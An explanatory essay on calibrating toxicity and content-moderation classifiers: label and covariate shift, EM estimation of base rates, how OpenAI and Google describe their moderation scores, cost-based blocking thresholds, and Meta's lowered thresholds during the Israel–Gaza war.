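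In other cases, the label follows from the text. For example, readers judge whether a product review is helpful by its length, pictures and tone. Covariate shift occurs when the mix of texts changes but readers still judge the same text in the same way. Wu and Resnick think many social media settings are of this kind, because a comment's words cause readers to see it as toxic or not.

A calibration curve can change under covariate shift even though the probability of the label stays fixed for each *text*, because the curve gives the probability for each *score*, which many different texts share. Suppose that two kinds of comment score 0.6: sarcastic put-downs, which raters label toxic 70% of the time, and cheerful swearing, which they label toxic 10% of the time. If the two kinds are equally common, 40% of comments at 0.6 are labelled toxic. If nine in ten are cheerful swearing during a football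 final, the share falls to 16%, even though raters label each kind of comment toxic as often as before.

Tasche (2022), in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift*, calls covariate shift "fragile" for this reason. He proved that when texts are reduced to a simpler summary, such as a score, covariate shift still holds for every possible change in the mix of texts only if the summary keeps all the information that the text holds about the label. Label shift still holds with any classifier, because if the texts within each class have the same distribution as before, so do their scores. Covariate shift better fits the way people judge comments, but reducing comments to scores can more easily break it.

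### Errors under the wrong assumption

To measure how much error the wrong assumption causes, Wu and Resnick simulated pairs of streams, each with 20,000 items whose labels they knew. They calibrated on up to 2,000 labelled items from the first stream, then estimated the base rate of the second under each assumption.

| What really stayed fixed | Classifier | True base rate, first and second stream | Estimate with fixed densities | Estimate with fixed curve |
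|---|---|---|---|---|
| Densities | Strong | 20%, 60% | 60.2% | 52.6% |
| Densities | Weak | 20%, 60% | 60.5% | 23.9% |
| Curve | Strong | 23.1%, 59.7% | 63.1% | 58.2% |
| Curve | Weak | 31.2%, 33.4% | 98.0% | 33.3% |

With the strong classifier, the wrong assumption caused errors of 3 to 8 percentage points. With the weak one, the errors were much larger. When the true base rate rose from 20% to 60%, the estimate from the fixed curve rose by only about 4 points, because a weak classifier's calibrated probabilities stay close to the old base rate. In the last row, the classifier was so poor that its calibrated probabilities ranged only from about 27% to 38%. Many more items scored high in the second stream, and although this meant very little, using the fixed densities produced an estimate of 98%.

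Nobody knows the true base rates for the real comments of 2022. Each week, the two estimates differed by much more than the sampling error. Towards the end of the year, Twitter's estimated base rate was lower than Reddit's using the fixed densities but higher using the fixed curve.

When Perspective changed in May, the estimates dropped sharply with fixed densities but barely moved with a fixed curve, rising slightly on Reddit and YouTube and falling slightly on Twitter. It's unlikely that people on all three platforms became much more polite in the same week and stayed that way, so Wu and Resnick take this as one reason to favour the fixed curve for toxicity. The evidence is fairly weak, because it shows how the methods cope with a new classifier, and the question is how they cope with new comments.

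The University of Michigan's *H|O|T Speech Metric*, a public tracker of hateful, offensive and toxic comments, passes Perspective's scores through a calibration curve. It found no significant rise in such comments on X in the months after Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022. If a fixed curve damps every change, the tracker could have missed a modest rise.

Wu and Resnick suggest two ways to choose between the assumptions. A researcher can run the procedure with two unrelated classifiers and prefer the assumption under which their estimates agree. Or the researcher can label a second sample from a later period and check directly whether the curve or the densities stayed the same.

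### Estimating an unknown base rate from unlabelled scores

The label-shift formula needs the new base rate, which an operator usually doesn't know. Saerens and colleagues showed how to estimate it from the new scores alone. Their method is a case of the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm, which alternates between guessing the missing labels and updating the quantity that depends on them:

1. Start with the old base rate.
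2. Use the formula to correct every new item's probability to the current base rate.
3. Take the average of the corrected probabilities as the next base rate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the base rate stops changing.

In the second month of the example above, the calibrated probabilities are 0.6 for 200 comments and 0.05 for 800. Their average, 16%, is the fixed-curve estimate. But if the base rate has risen to 16%, the formula gives probabilities of 0.71 and 0.08, which average 20.5%. Further rounds give 23.6% and 25.7%, and the estimate eventually settles at 29.5%, the figure for fixed densities. The fixed-curve estimate is therefore the result of stopping EM after one round. Each round raises the likelihood of the new scores or leaves it unchanged, but in principle the algorithm can get stuck short of the best answer.

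Saerens and colleagues tested EM on artificial data, using a neural network trained on equal numbers of two classes. When the true base rate in the new data was 20%, EM's average estimate was 21.4%, and when it was 10%, the estimate was 14.7%. An older method, which counts the classifier's yes-or-no decisions and corrects the count for its known error rates, gave 24.2% and 18.1%. On a set of diabetes records with a true rate of 20%, EM estimated 24.8%, and using that estimate to correct the network's outputs raised its accuracy from 67.4% to 76.3%. These are good results for common conditions, but in moderation, where the true rate may be 1%, an error of 4 or 5 points would be several times larger than the rate itself.

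EM also needs calibrated probabilities as input. Given the raw scores of 0.9 and 0.05 from the first month and the correct base rate of 10.5%, it settles at 16.9%, even though that base rate came from the same stream. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) explains that when nothing has changed, EM returns the starting base rate only if that rate equals the classifier's average output on the old data. Here the raw scores average 13.5%. The paper recommends a form of calibration that removes this kind of bias, and found that without such calibration EM could do more harm than good when researchers took the starting rate from the labels.

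Even so, *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) still counts EM among the state-of-the-art methods, with the same warning about calibration. Correction also fails at the ends of the scale, because odds of zero stay zero whatever they are multiplied by. In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026), some classifiers first narrowed the list of possible labels. When that step excluded the correct label, that label had a probability of zero, and no correction for the base rate could recover it.

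### When users change what they write

EM attributes every change in the scores to the base rate, so it would give a wrong estimate if users learned to misspell their insults. In the example stream, 105 of 1,000 comments would still be toxic, but if half of the 60 toxic comments that used to score 0.9 now scored 0.05, only 70 comments would be left at 0.9. EM would put the base rate at 4.8%, and an operator would believe that toxicity had more than halved when it had not changed. The fixed curve would give a closer estimate, 8.9%, because it damps the change.

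Correcting the scores with EM's estimate would make them less accurate. Comments scored 0.05 would get a probability of 2.2%, though 8.1% of them are now toxic. Saerens and colleagues offer a statistical test for whether the base rate has changed, but it can't detect the error in EM's estimate because it also assumes fixed densities. With these 1,000 comments, the test would show a highly significant fall in the base rate.

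*Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* proposes dividing each class into subclasses whose proportions can change separately. Toxic comments could then shift from open insults to sarcasm without distorting the estimate. The remedy is partial, because a spelling that nobody used in the original data belongs to no existing subclass. González and colleagues tested six estimation methods on several simulated kinds of change and found that none was robust to every kind. Many that coped with label shift failed on the other kinds.

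A newer approach tries to repair the calibration curve itself with multicalibration, which requires probabilities to be right within groups of similar texts as well as on average. In the football example, a multicalibrated classifier would give put-downs 0.7 and cheerful swearing 0.1, and the estimate would stay correct when the mix changed. In *Unbiased Prevalence Estimation with Multicalibrated LLMs*, Linder, Leeper and colleagues (2026) proved that multicalibration is enough for unbiased estimates under covariate shift, and it substantially reduced errors when they classified political texts from four countries. But the calibration data must cover the features on which the new texts differ, so an operator needs some idea in advance of what will change.

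Pinterest avoids these assumptions by labelling a fresh sample every day. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that picks posts with a chance proportional to their views and risk score. A language model then labels them according to the written policy. A post that was ten times as likely to be picked counts a tenth as much, so a bad risk score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. Using a language model instead of human reviewers cut the cost by a factor of more than ten, which made daily labelling affordable.

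A low base rate also magnifies the effect of the language model's own mistakes. If 0.1% of views go to posts that break a rule, and the model catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, the measured rate is 0.19%, nearly twice the true one. Dobi and colleagues therefore have people check some of the labels and correct the estimate once the model's false-positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate.

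## What OpenAI and Google say their moderation scores mean

OpenAI offers developers a free moderation endpoint, which scores any text or image they send, and Google builds filters into its Gemini models. Both companies have described their moderation scores as probabilities. If that description is right, a developer can calculate the best threshold from how bad it is to block harmless content and to allow harmful content, without labelling any texts. Otherwise, the same calculation can produce a filter that does more damage than having none.

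### OpenAI's descriptions since 2022

OpenAI launched its moderation endpoint on 10 August 2022 (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022, *New and improved content moderation tooling*). In its early documentation, quoted in the forum thread *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, OpenAI described the scores as raw outputs that denote the model's confidence that a text violates the company's policy, and warned that they "should not be interpreted as probabilities".

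On 26 September 2024, OpenAI released a new model built on GPT-4o and took the opposite position. In *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024), it said the new scores "more accurately represent the probability" that content violates the relevant policies. In a forum post, *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model*, it called the scores "calibrated" and said that thresholds set for one model should work very similarly with later ones. It published a chart of how well the model ranks texts in different languages, but no calibration curve. A month later, Liu and colleagues still left commercial services out of their calibration tests.

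As of November 2026, the guide is more cautious. OpenAI describes each score as the model's confidence that the input contains content in the category, and has dropped both the old warning and the word "probability". It says it will keep upgrading the model and that policies based on the scores "may need recalibration over time", which is hard to reconcile with what it said about thresholds in 2024. This at least warns developers, whereas Jigsaw often retrained Perspective without warning its users. OpenAI also advises developers to treat scores as signals for their own policies, "not as an automatic blocking decision".

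One forum user ran the same text through the old and new models in 2024:

| Category | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Hate | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Violence | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Graphic violence | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.00017 | 0.00009 |

After the switch, a developer who blocked harassment scores above 0.5 would have started blocking this text, and one who blocked graphic violence scores above 0.4 would have stopped. This example shows that developers couldn't safely reuse their old thresholds with the new model, but one text isn't enough to tell which model is better calibrated.

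The meaning of the labels has also changed. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang et al., 2022) describes the original labelling rules, under which a neutral depiction of violence in context did not count as undesired. The current violence category covers any content that depicts death, violence or physical injury. OpenAI's example is a frame from a war film, which scores above 0.8. As a probability that the current label applies, 0.8 may even be too low, because a battle scene plainly depicts violence. Under the 2022 rules, the same frame might not have counted as undesired, and neither label measures whether showing it would hurt anyone.

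### A subcategory that outscores its category

OpenAI's forum post includes a sample output for the text "I want to kill them!" sent with a photograph of a crowd in a street. The scores are 0.99 for violence, 0.63 for threatening harassment, and 0.30 for harassment.

These numbers can't all be correct probabilities. OpenAI defines threatening harassment as harassment that also includes violence or serious harm, so all threatening harassment is also harassment. A text therefore can't be more likely to be threatening harassment than to be harassment. The subcategory also scores higher than its category in the sample's scores for illicit content (0.23) and violent illicit content (0.24), and in the forum user's new scores for hate (0.88) and threatening hate (0.92).

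At least one of the two harassment scores is wrong for this text, and a developer who sees only the output can't tell which. This doesn't prove that the scores are miscalibrated, because calibration concerns averages over many texts, and an error on this text could cancel against errors on others. The design of the 2022 model suggests how such an error can happen. Markov and colleagues gave each category its own output layers because they found that this kept the categories from interfering with one another, so nothing prevents a subcategory's score from exceeding its category's.

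### How OpenAI chose its training texts

Most of what people send to OpenAI's models is harmless. Markov and colleagues found an undesired label on only 3.4% of texts drawn at random from OpenAI's traffic, and hateful threats in only 0.017% of sampled prompts. Annotators who read random texts would spend nearly all their time on harmless ones, so the team used its latest model to choose what to label. It scored a large random sample and drew texts from it in three ways:

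- at random, to keep part of the data representative
- from texts that scored above a threshold in some category
- from texts that scored closest to 0.5, where the model was least certain

In one experiment, about 40% of the texts chosen this way had an undesired label, compared with 3.4% of random texts. After three rounds of labelling and retraining, the models trained on the chosen texts performed better in every category than models trained on random texts.

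The label-shift formula doesn't establish that the resulting scores are far too high for ordinary traffic. If a classifier is calibrated on data with a 40% base rate and the real rate is 3.4%, the formula turns a score of 0.5 into a probability of 0.05, and 0.9 into 0.32. But it assumes that the harmless texts in the training data resemble harmless texts in general. The team picked texts that looked suspicious to the model, so its harmless examples were unusually hard to classify.

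The team also picked the texts before anyone had labelled them. As with the election tweets, picking more high-scoring texts changes the mix but not how often a given kind of text gets the label. In principle, a flexible enough network trained on such a sample would still learn the right probabilities.

The rest of the training data doesn't have this safeguard. The largest training set in one set of experiments combined about 90,000 public texts, 69,000 synthetic ones and 60,000 from OpenAI's traffic, so only 27% came from the traffic the model was meant to score. Training on public data sets can give a model associations that don't hold elsewhere. An early model gave high hate scores to texts containing the "#" character, probably because many of its hateful examples were tweets. Another sometimes classified the bare phrase "all immigrants" as hate. Of the 21 training examples with that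 phrase, 17 (81%) were undesired. A high score for the phrase could accurately reflect those 21 examples, but it is weak evidence of how often people who write "all immigrants" are being hateful.

These effects could push scores either way, so the selection method alone doesn't show whether the scores are too high. Finding out would require comparing them with labels on live traffic. OpenAI has mainly reported the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises how precision changes as a lower threshold catches more of the labelled texts. Like the AUC, it depends only on the order of the scores. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists an AUPRC for each category, from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content, but no measure of calibration.

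### An image flagged at 0.35

Besides the scores, the endpoint returns a yes-or-no flag for each category. In the forum thread *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a developer reports that OpenAI's model flagged an image for violence with a score of 0.35. The developer wanted to allow harmless pictures of weapons or skulls and asked whether they could sensibly ignore flags with scores below 0.5. Another user replied that OpenAI does not publish the cutoffs for its flags, that they are not 0.5, and that OpenAI had probably tuned them by hand for each category.

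A flag at 0.35 is consistent with the claim that the scores are calibrated. A company can reasonably flag an image that is probably acceptable if it thinks missing a violent image is worse than flagging a harmless one. The developer's proposed cutoff of 0.5 would be right only if the two mistakes were equally bad.

Developers who reach the endpoint through someone else's software may never see OpenAI's wording. *OpenAI Moderation*, a page in Mozilla.ai's documentation, describes a wrapper that passes texts to the endpoint and returns what the page calls a "calibrated per-category probability score". By default, the wrapper rejects a text if OpenAI flags it or if any category scores above 0.5. The page describes the scores of an older model, text-moderation-latest, in the same way, although OpenAI said it had calibrated the new one. It also credits Markov and colleagues with describing the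 calibration, but the "calibration sessions" in their paper were meetings to settle ambiguous cases so that annotators would label texts consistently.

The wrapper reduces the 13 category scores to one by taking the highest. Even if every score were a correct probability, the highest would not be the probability that the text belongs in at least one category. If each of 13 independent categories had a probability of 0.1, the highest would be 0.1, but the probability that at least one applied would be about 0.75. OpenAI's categories overlap a lot, so the real gap is smaller, but it varies from text to text.

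*Trust The Typical* (2026) similarly refers to the "output probabilities" of Perspective and OpenAI's endpoint and subtracts the highest from 1 to get a safety score. For a guard model that returned only a verdict, the researchers assigned the numbers themselves, such as 0.9 for "safe" and 0.1 for "unsafe". This does little harm in their tests, which use ranking metrics, but a reader who saw a safety score of 0.9 couldn't tell that a researcher had assigned it.

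### Gemini's probability and severity scores

Google uses separate scores for the likelihood and severity of harm, which a single score can conflate. According to *Safety and content filters*, Google's documentation for Gemini on Google Cloud, the probability score reflects how likely a response is to be associated with a harm such as harassment or hate speech, and the severity score reflects how harmful the response might be. Both run from 0 to 1, and Google sorts each into four levels: negligible, low, medium and high.

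Google's *Safety settings*, the guide to a separate service for developers, uses the sentences "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up" to show how probability differs from severity. The first might be more likely to count as unsafe, while a reader might consider the second more severe. A filter that uses only probability could therefore block the first sentence and allow the second.

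Whether severity counts depends on where the developer sets the filter:

| Where the developer sets the filter | What the filter uses |
|---|---|
| Gemini API on Google Cloud, severity method (default) | Probability or severity, whichever reaches the chosen level |
| Gemini API on Google Cloud, probability method | Probability only |
| Google Cloud console | Probability only |
| Developer service and Google AI Studio | Probability only |

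In a sample output in the Google Cloud documentation, a response has a hate-speech probability score of 0.11, rated negligible, and a severity score of 0.28, rated low. If a developer blocks hate speech at "low and above", the default method blocks this response because of its severity, but the probability method does not. A developer who moves the same setting from the API to the console will get a different filter.

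The levels are also hard to interpret because the boundaries between them seem to vary by category. In Google's samples, a severity of 0.22 counts as medium for harassment, 0.28 as low for hate speech, and 0.77 as medium for attempts to get round the model's safety rules. However, the samples may come from different versions of the filters.

Google keeps the filters fixed for each released version of Gemini but may change them in future versions, so a developer can rely on a tested setting until switching versions. On recent models, the adjustable filters are off by default because Google considers the models safe enough without them for most uses.

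### Insults to the universe

Google demonstrates its filters by asking Gemini for five rude remarks that someone might make to the universe after stubbing a toe in the dark. A separate instruction tells the model to be as mean as possible, and the sample code sets the blocking threshold for each category to "low and above". In the Python sample, the response gets a harassment probability of 0.716 and a severity of 0.308. Both count as medium, so the filter blocks the response.

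If 0.716 were the probability of a harm event, we should be able to name the event. On its Cloud page, Google defines harassment as threatening, intimidating, bullying or abusive comments "targeting another individual". The list targets the universe, which is not an individual and can't be hurt. Its only certain reader is the person with the sore toe, who asked for it.

The model, following its instruction to be mean, might have mocked the user's clumsiness and upset them. Or the user might have used the best insult on a colleague. To estimate the probability of either event, someone would have to follow many users who received similar responses and count how often it happened. The two estimates would almost certainly differ, and there is no reason to expect either to be near 72%.

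At most, a score of 0.716 could plausibly mean that a rater would label about 72% of responses with that score as harassment, and the percentage would depend on the rater's definition. Google's guide to the developer service describes harassment as abusive or threatening content, or content meant to bully, torment or ridicule, and doesn't mention an individual. Abuse shouted at the universe could meet that description but not one that requires an individual target, so the same score can't be the right probability under both definitions if raters apply them literally.

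Google publishes sample outputs for the same request in other programming languages. The Java sample has a harassment probability of 0.459 and was blocked, while the Go sample has 0.0003 and was not. The scores describe the responses, and Gemini writes a new response each time, so an operator can't use one of these scores to judge how risky the *request* is. For the same reason, the variation doesn't show that the filter is inconsistent.

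### The cost-based threshold

Suppose that a text has the label with probability *p*. An operator who blocks it makes a mistake if the text is harmless, which happens with probability 1 − *p*. An operator who allows it makes a mistake with probability *p*. If correct decisions cost nothing, the expected costs are:

cost of blocking = (1 − p) × cost of a false block

cost of allowing = p × cost of a miss

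Blocking is better when the first is smaller than the second. Rearranging gives the rule:

block if p > cost of a false block / (cost of a false block + cost of a miss)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a more general formula for the threshold, in which correct decisions can also have costs. In the earlier example, a false block costs 1, a miss costs 5 and the threshold is 0.17. If every correct block also leads to an appeal that costs 1 to answer, blocking a bad text saves only 4, and the threshold rises to 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2.

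Only the ratio of the costs matters:

| Cost of a miss, if a false block costs 1 | Threshold |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.2 |
| 99 | 0.01 |
| 9,999 | 0.0001 |

The first row might suit the stubbed toe example. If allowing the insults does a hundredth as much damage as refusing a harmless request, the operator should allow them even if 0.716 is a perfectly calibrated probability of the harassment label. The last row might suit sexual content involving minors. In the forum user's comparison, the old model's score for that category was above 0.0001 and the new model's was below it, so the decision on the same text would have changed. Applying such a threshold would require scores accurate to the fourth decimal place, and checking that accuracy would take a huge number of labels.

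The rule also shows how bad a miss must be, relative to a false flag, to justify a given threshold. If OpenAI's violence scores are calibrated, flagging at 0.35 makes sense only if a miss is at least 1.9 times as bad as a false flag (0.65/0.35). In Google's samples, a probability of 0.23 is negligible and 0.46 is medium, so the low level probably starts between them. Under the probability method, Google's strictest setting would then suit an operator who considers a miss between 1.2 and 3.4 times as bad as a false block. That ratio seems far too low for instructions that could help someone build a weapon, although Google also relies on Gemini itself to refuse such requests.

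The loss from a miss can differ from text to text. In Elkan's example, a bank that approves a fraudulent credit card payment loses the full amount, so it can be rational to refuse a large payment that is probably legitimate. In moderation, the loss could depend on severity. Suppose the sentence about the punch has a probability of 0.4 and a miss would mean a loss of 1, while the sentence about the slashing has a probability of 0.2 and a miss would mean a loss of 9. Their thresholds are 0.5 and 0.1, so the operator should allow the first sentence and block the second, even though the first is twice as likely to have the label.

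Google's default method blocks a response if either its probability score or its severity score reaches the chosen level, so it blocks a severe response however low the probability. The cost-based rule would instead weigh the two scores against each other. To apply it, an operator would need to know how much worse a severity of 0.6 is than one of 0.3, and can't work that out from a score with no stated unit.

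### When the probability is wrong

The cost-based rule is only as good as the probabilities an operator puts into it. Take an invented stream of 10,000 texts and a classifier whose scores are too high, as Perspective's were on election tweets:

| Score | Texts | With the label | Actual probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 200 | 100 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 300 | 45 | 0.15 |
| 0.3 | 500 | 25 | 0.05 |
| 0.02 | 9,000 | 45 | 0.005 |

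If a false block costs 1 and a miss costs 4, the threshold is 0.2. An operator who treats the scores as probabilities will block every text that scores 0.3 or more. Only the texts that score 0.9 actually have a probability above 0.2. The total costs of the possible policies are:

| Texts blocked | False blocks | Misses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 215 | 860 |
| Score of 0.9 | 100 | 115 | 560 |
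| Score of 0.6 or more | 355 | 70 | 635 |
| Score of 0.3 or more | 830 | 45 | 1,010 |
| All | 9,785 | 0 | 9,785 |

Applying the correct formula to miscalibrated scores costs the operator 1,010, compared with 860 for switching the classifier off and 560 for the best policy. The ranking is still correct, since texts with higher scores are always more likely to have the label.

Scores that are too low cause the opposite mistake. Suppose a miss counts as a loss of 99 and a wrongful block as a loss of 1, so the threshold is 0.01. Suppose also that 1,000 texts score 0.005, although 20 of them have the label. The rule allows all 1,000, and the 20 misses produce a total loss of 1,980. Blocking them all would have produced a loss of 980. The gap between the score and the true frequency is only 1.5 percentage points, which would hardly affect the expected calibration error (ECE).

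An operator can avoid the problem by choosing the threshold from the second table instead of from the formula. Elkan recommends this for naive Bayes classifiers, which tend to rank items correctly but give probabilities too close to 0 or 1. Sheng and Ling tested the idea on 12 data sets in *Thresholding for Making Classifiers Cost-sensitive*. For each possible threshold, they added up the cost of the mistakes on labelled examples not used in training, then chose the threshold with the lowest total. This clearly beat the formula on nine data sets and matched it exactly on one. The classifiers were decision trees and the data did not involve moderation, but the method needs only scores, labels and costs.

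The resulting threshold is suited to only one set of error weights and one stream of texts. If the operator decides to give a miss a weight of 10 instead of 4, they have to repeat the search on the labelled sample. With calibrated probabilities, they could just calculate the new threshold from the formula.

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025), a large audit of five commercial services, suggests how much the right threshold can vary. The researchers ran more than five million queries between March and August 2024, before OpenAI released its new model. Half the texts in each data set were hateful. On a set focused on implied stereotypes, OpenAI's endpoint missed 53% of the hateful texts and flagged 9% of the others. On a set of short, explicit posts, it missed 9% of the hateful texts and flagged 41% of the others. An operator who considered both mistakes equally bad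 would probably want a lower threshold for the stereotypes and a higher one for the explicit posts.

Hartmann and colleagues also note that the services' AUC tended to be higher than their accuracy, which they take as a sign that poor thresholds contributed to the errors. This is weaker evidence, because AUC is often higher than accuracy even at the best threshold. If the scores of the two classes followed bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.81, OpenAI's figure for the stereotypes, would allow an accuracy of at most about 73%. The endpoint's accuracy was 67%, so a better threshold might have raised it by about 6 points. Hartmann and colleagues ask providers to give developers better guidance on setting thresholds. A provider could explain how to search for a threshold, but it couldn't choose the best one without labels from the developer's own traffic and the developer's view of how bad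 each kind of mistake is.

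## Meta's confidence thresholds in the Israel–Gaza war and after

Meta sets thresholds for all of Facebook and Instagram, whereas a developer who sets a bad threshold for OpenAI's or Google's filters affects only the users of one application. In October 2023, Meta lowered several of its thresholds within days in response to the Israel–Gaza war. Journalists, US senators and Meta's Oversight Board have since learned much of what it changed, but far less about how often the classifiers were right at the new thresholds.

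### What Meta lowered

After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023 and Israel began its military campaign in Gaza, violent images and hateful comments surged on Meta's platforms. Meta lowered what it calls confidence thresholds, the scores above which its systems act without waiting for human review, for several classifiers. Accounts of the episode can easily confuse these classifiers with one another.

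One of these classifiers detects violent and graphic content. Meta told the Oversight Board, a body it created to hear appeals against its moderation decisions, that it had lowered the threshold for removing such content from Israel and Gaza in every language. The Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* decision gives neither the old threshold nor the new one. According to The Forward's *Meta inappropriately removed content related to Israel-Hamas war, oversight board concludes*, Meta also lowered its thresholds for removing hate speech, incitement and bullying.

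The Wall Street Journal's *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments in the Palestinian Territories* (Schechner, Horwitz and Purnell, 2023) reported that Meta's managers made Instagram's comment filters stricter across the region. Hateful comments kept appearing, especially from the Palestinian territories, so Meta made the filters stricter again, but only there. According to the article's figures, which Senator Elizabeth Warren cited in a letter to Meta that December, the threshold for the classifier that detects hostile speech in comments was normally 80%. Meta cut it to 40% across much of the Middle East and then to 25% in the Palestinian territories. Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war* gives the same three figures.

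| Automatic action | Where Meta lowered the threshold | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Removing graphic posts | Israel and Gaza | No public figure |
| Hiding hostile comments | Much of the Middle East | 80% to 40% |
| Hiding hostile comments | Palestinian territories | 40% to 25% |
| Withholding borderline posts from recommendations | Facebook and Instagram | No public figure |

The last row comes from Human Rights Watch's *Meta's Broken Promises* (2023), which describes a temporary change that Meta announced on 13 October.

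The percentages all come from the Journal, whose reporters had seen internal documents, so later accounts don't independently confirm them. Meta has confirmed to the Senate only the direction of the change. Warren (2024) quotes a reply in which Meta admitted to lowering "the confidence level" for automatic action. She complained that Meta had not acknowledged using a lower threshold for the Palestinian territories than for the rest of the region.

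The Journal reported that Meta had not been using its Hebrew hostile-speech classifier on Instagram comments, because it lacked the data to make the classifier work properly. Those comments were not being scored, so lowering the threshold had little effect in Hebrew.

### What the percentages would mean

Warren wrote that Meta normally hides comments only when its systems are "80% certain", and that in the Palestinian territories it hid anything with at least a 25% chance of breaking the rules. Ynetnews calls the same number a "risk". Meta's word, "confidence", could mean a probability or only that a comment ranks high compared with others.

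If the scores were calibrated, we could infer from the thresholds how Meta weighed missed violations against wrongly hidden comments. Under the cost-based rule, a threshold of 80% means treating a missed violation as a quarter as bad as hiding a harmless comment. At 40%, a miss is 1.5 times as bad, and at 25% it is three times as bad. Meta would therefore have increased the relative weight it gave to a miss sixfold across the region and twelvefold in the Palestinian territories.

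A threshold of 25% doesn't mean that three-quarters of the hidden comments are harmless, even with calibrated scores. That is true only of comments right at the threshold, and most of the others have higher scores. In an invented stream, 100 comments score 0.9, another 100 score 0.6, and 200 score 0.3. The table shows the mistakes if the scores are calibrated, and if only 50%, 20% and 5% of the comments at those scores actually break the rules:

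| Threshold | Comments hidden | Harmless, if scores are calibrated | Harmless, if scores are too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 100 | 10 | 50 |
| 0.40 | 200 | 50 | 130 |
| 0.25 | 400 | 190 | 320 |

Lowering the threshold hides many more harmless comments in either case. With calibrated scores, Meta would know roughly how many to expect.

The regional cut may not have reflected a change in values. If violating comments become six times as common relative to harmless ones, a calibrated score of 0.40 corresponds to a probability of 80% under the label-shift formula. A threshold of 0.40 then applies the same standard as 0.80 did before. Ynetnews mentions a five- to tenfold increase in comments, but doesn't specify whether this means all comments or only hateful ones. If hateful comments increased that much while harmless ones stayed level, a score of 0.40 would correspond to a probability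 between 77% and 87%. For 0.25, the range would be 63% to 77%, so the Palestinian threshold would still be somewhat stricter than the old one.

That calculation assumes the scores were calibrated before the war and that wartime comments resembled earlier ones within each class. Both are doubtful. A war brings new slogans, and people use familiar words such as "martyr" or "resistance" in more varied ways.

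According to Ynetnews, a Meta spokesperson gave the Journal a different reason for the Palestinian threshold. More comments from Palestinians broke the rules, the spokesperson said, which forced Meta to lower the threshold to match its results in other regions. Presumably the aim was to leave a similar share of violating comments visible everywhere. Where violations are more common, that requires a stricter filter, which also hides more harmless comments. A comment that scored 0.3 would have stayed visible if its author was in Lebanon but been hidden if the author was in Ramallah. Some of Meta's Muslim employees objected, and one wrote that the company's words and actions seemed "completely opposed", since Meta had publicly promised to apply its policies equally around the world.

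### The Al-Shifa video

In the second week of November 2023, an Instagram user posted a video that appeared to show the aftermath of a strike at or near Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza City. It showed injured and lifeless people, including children. One child appeared to be dead, with a severe head wound. The caption, in Arabic and English, blamed the Israeli army and tagged human rights and news organizations.

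Meta's systems removed the post without human review. Meta's rules banned videos that showed internal organs outside a medical setting, but allowed adults to view images of violent death behind a warning screen. When the user appealed, Meta's systems rejected the appeal, again without human review, because the classifiers indicated "a high confidence level" that the video broke the rules.

The user then appealed to the Oversight Board. After the Board selected the case, Meta said it could not conclusively determine that the video showed internal organs. It called the video borderline and accepted that it should not have removed the post. Meta added that even if organs were visible, the post should have stayed up behind a warning screen because the user had shared it to raise awareness. Meta restored the video with a warning screen. The Board agreed with that decision but objected that Meta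 was still excluding the video from recommendations to adults.

The automatic appeal added no new evidence. If a classifier mistakes a head wound for exposed organs, it will probably make the same mistake on appeal. Even a score that was calibrated at removal can overstate the chance that an appealed post broke the rules, because people who have broken no rule are more likely to appeal. Suppose that 90 of 100 removed posts broke the rules, and that 10% of the users who broke them appeal, compared with 60% of those who did not. Meta would receive 15 appeals, 6 of them justified, so the classifier would have been correct on 90% of the removed posts but only 60% of the appealed ones.

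The classifier's score also covered only part of what Meta had to decide. According to the Board, Meta's automated systems did not seem able to put a warning screen on graphic videos that condemned violence or raised awareness of it. So even a perfectly accurate probability that a video showed organs would not have been the probability that Meta should remove the post, let alone that the post would hurt somebody. The Board pointed out that removing such posts can be dangerous, because people in a war zone may need the information to stay safe.

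### A value choice or a misleading score

Wrongful removals like this one can be explained in two ways. Meta may have known that a lower threshold would take down more harmless posts and accepted this in order to miss fewer harmful ones. Or the scores may have overstated the chance of a violation, so that Meta took down more harmless posts than it expected. Moving the threshold would correct a bad value choice, but misleading scores need recalibration.

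Meta told the Board that it had lowered the threshold for graphic content to prioritize safety, a value choice that made missed violations less likely and mistaken removals more likely. It also withheld strikes, its usual penalties, when its systems automatically removed copies of videos that its staff had already judged to break the rules. This reduced the damage a mistaken removal could do to someone's account but didn't restore the post.

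It is less clear whether Meta removed the Al-Shifa video from Instagram because of the lower threshold. The Forward attributes the removal to it, but the Board wrote only that the lower threshold may have made matters worse. Meta's "high confidence level" could mean that the video scored above even the pre-war threshold, in which case Meta would have removed it anyway. It could also mean that the score was high relative to the lowered threshold. The score would settle this, but neither Meta nor the Board has published it.

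Most of the evidence that the scores were misleading concerns language. The Intercept's *Instagram Hid a Comment. It Was Just Three Palestinian Flag Emojis* quotes an audit, commissioned by Meta before the war, which found that Meta's Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic than for other dialects. A single calibration curve for all Arabic would therefore probably not fit the dialect, although lower accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that scores are too high. Meta applied its lowest reported threshold to the people most likely to write in Palestinian Arabic.

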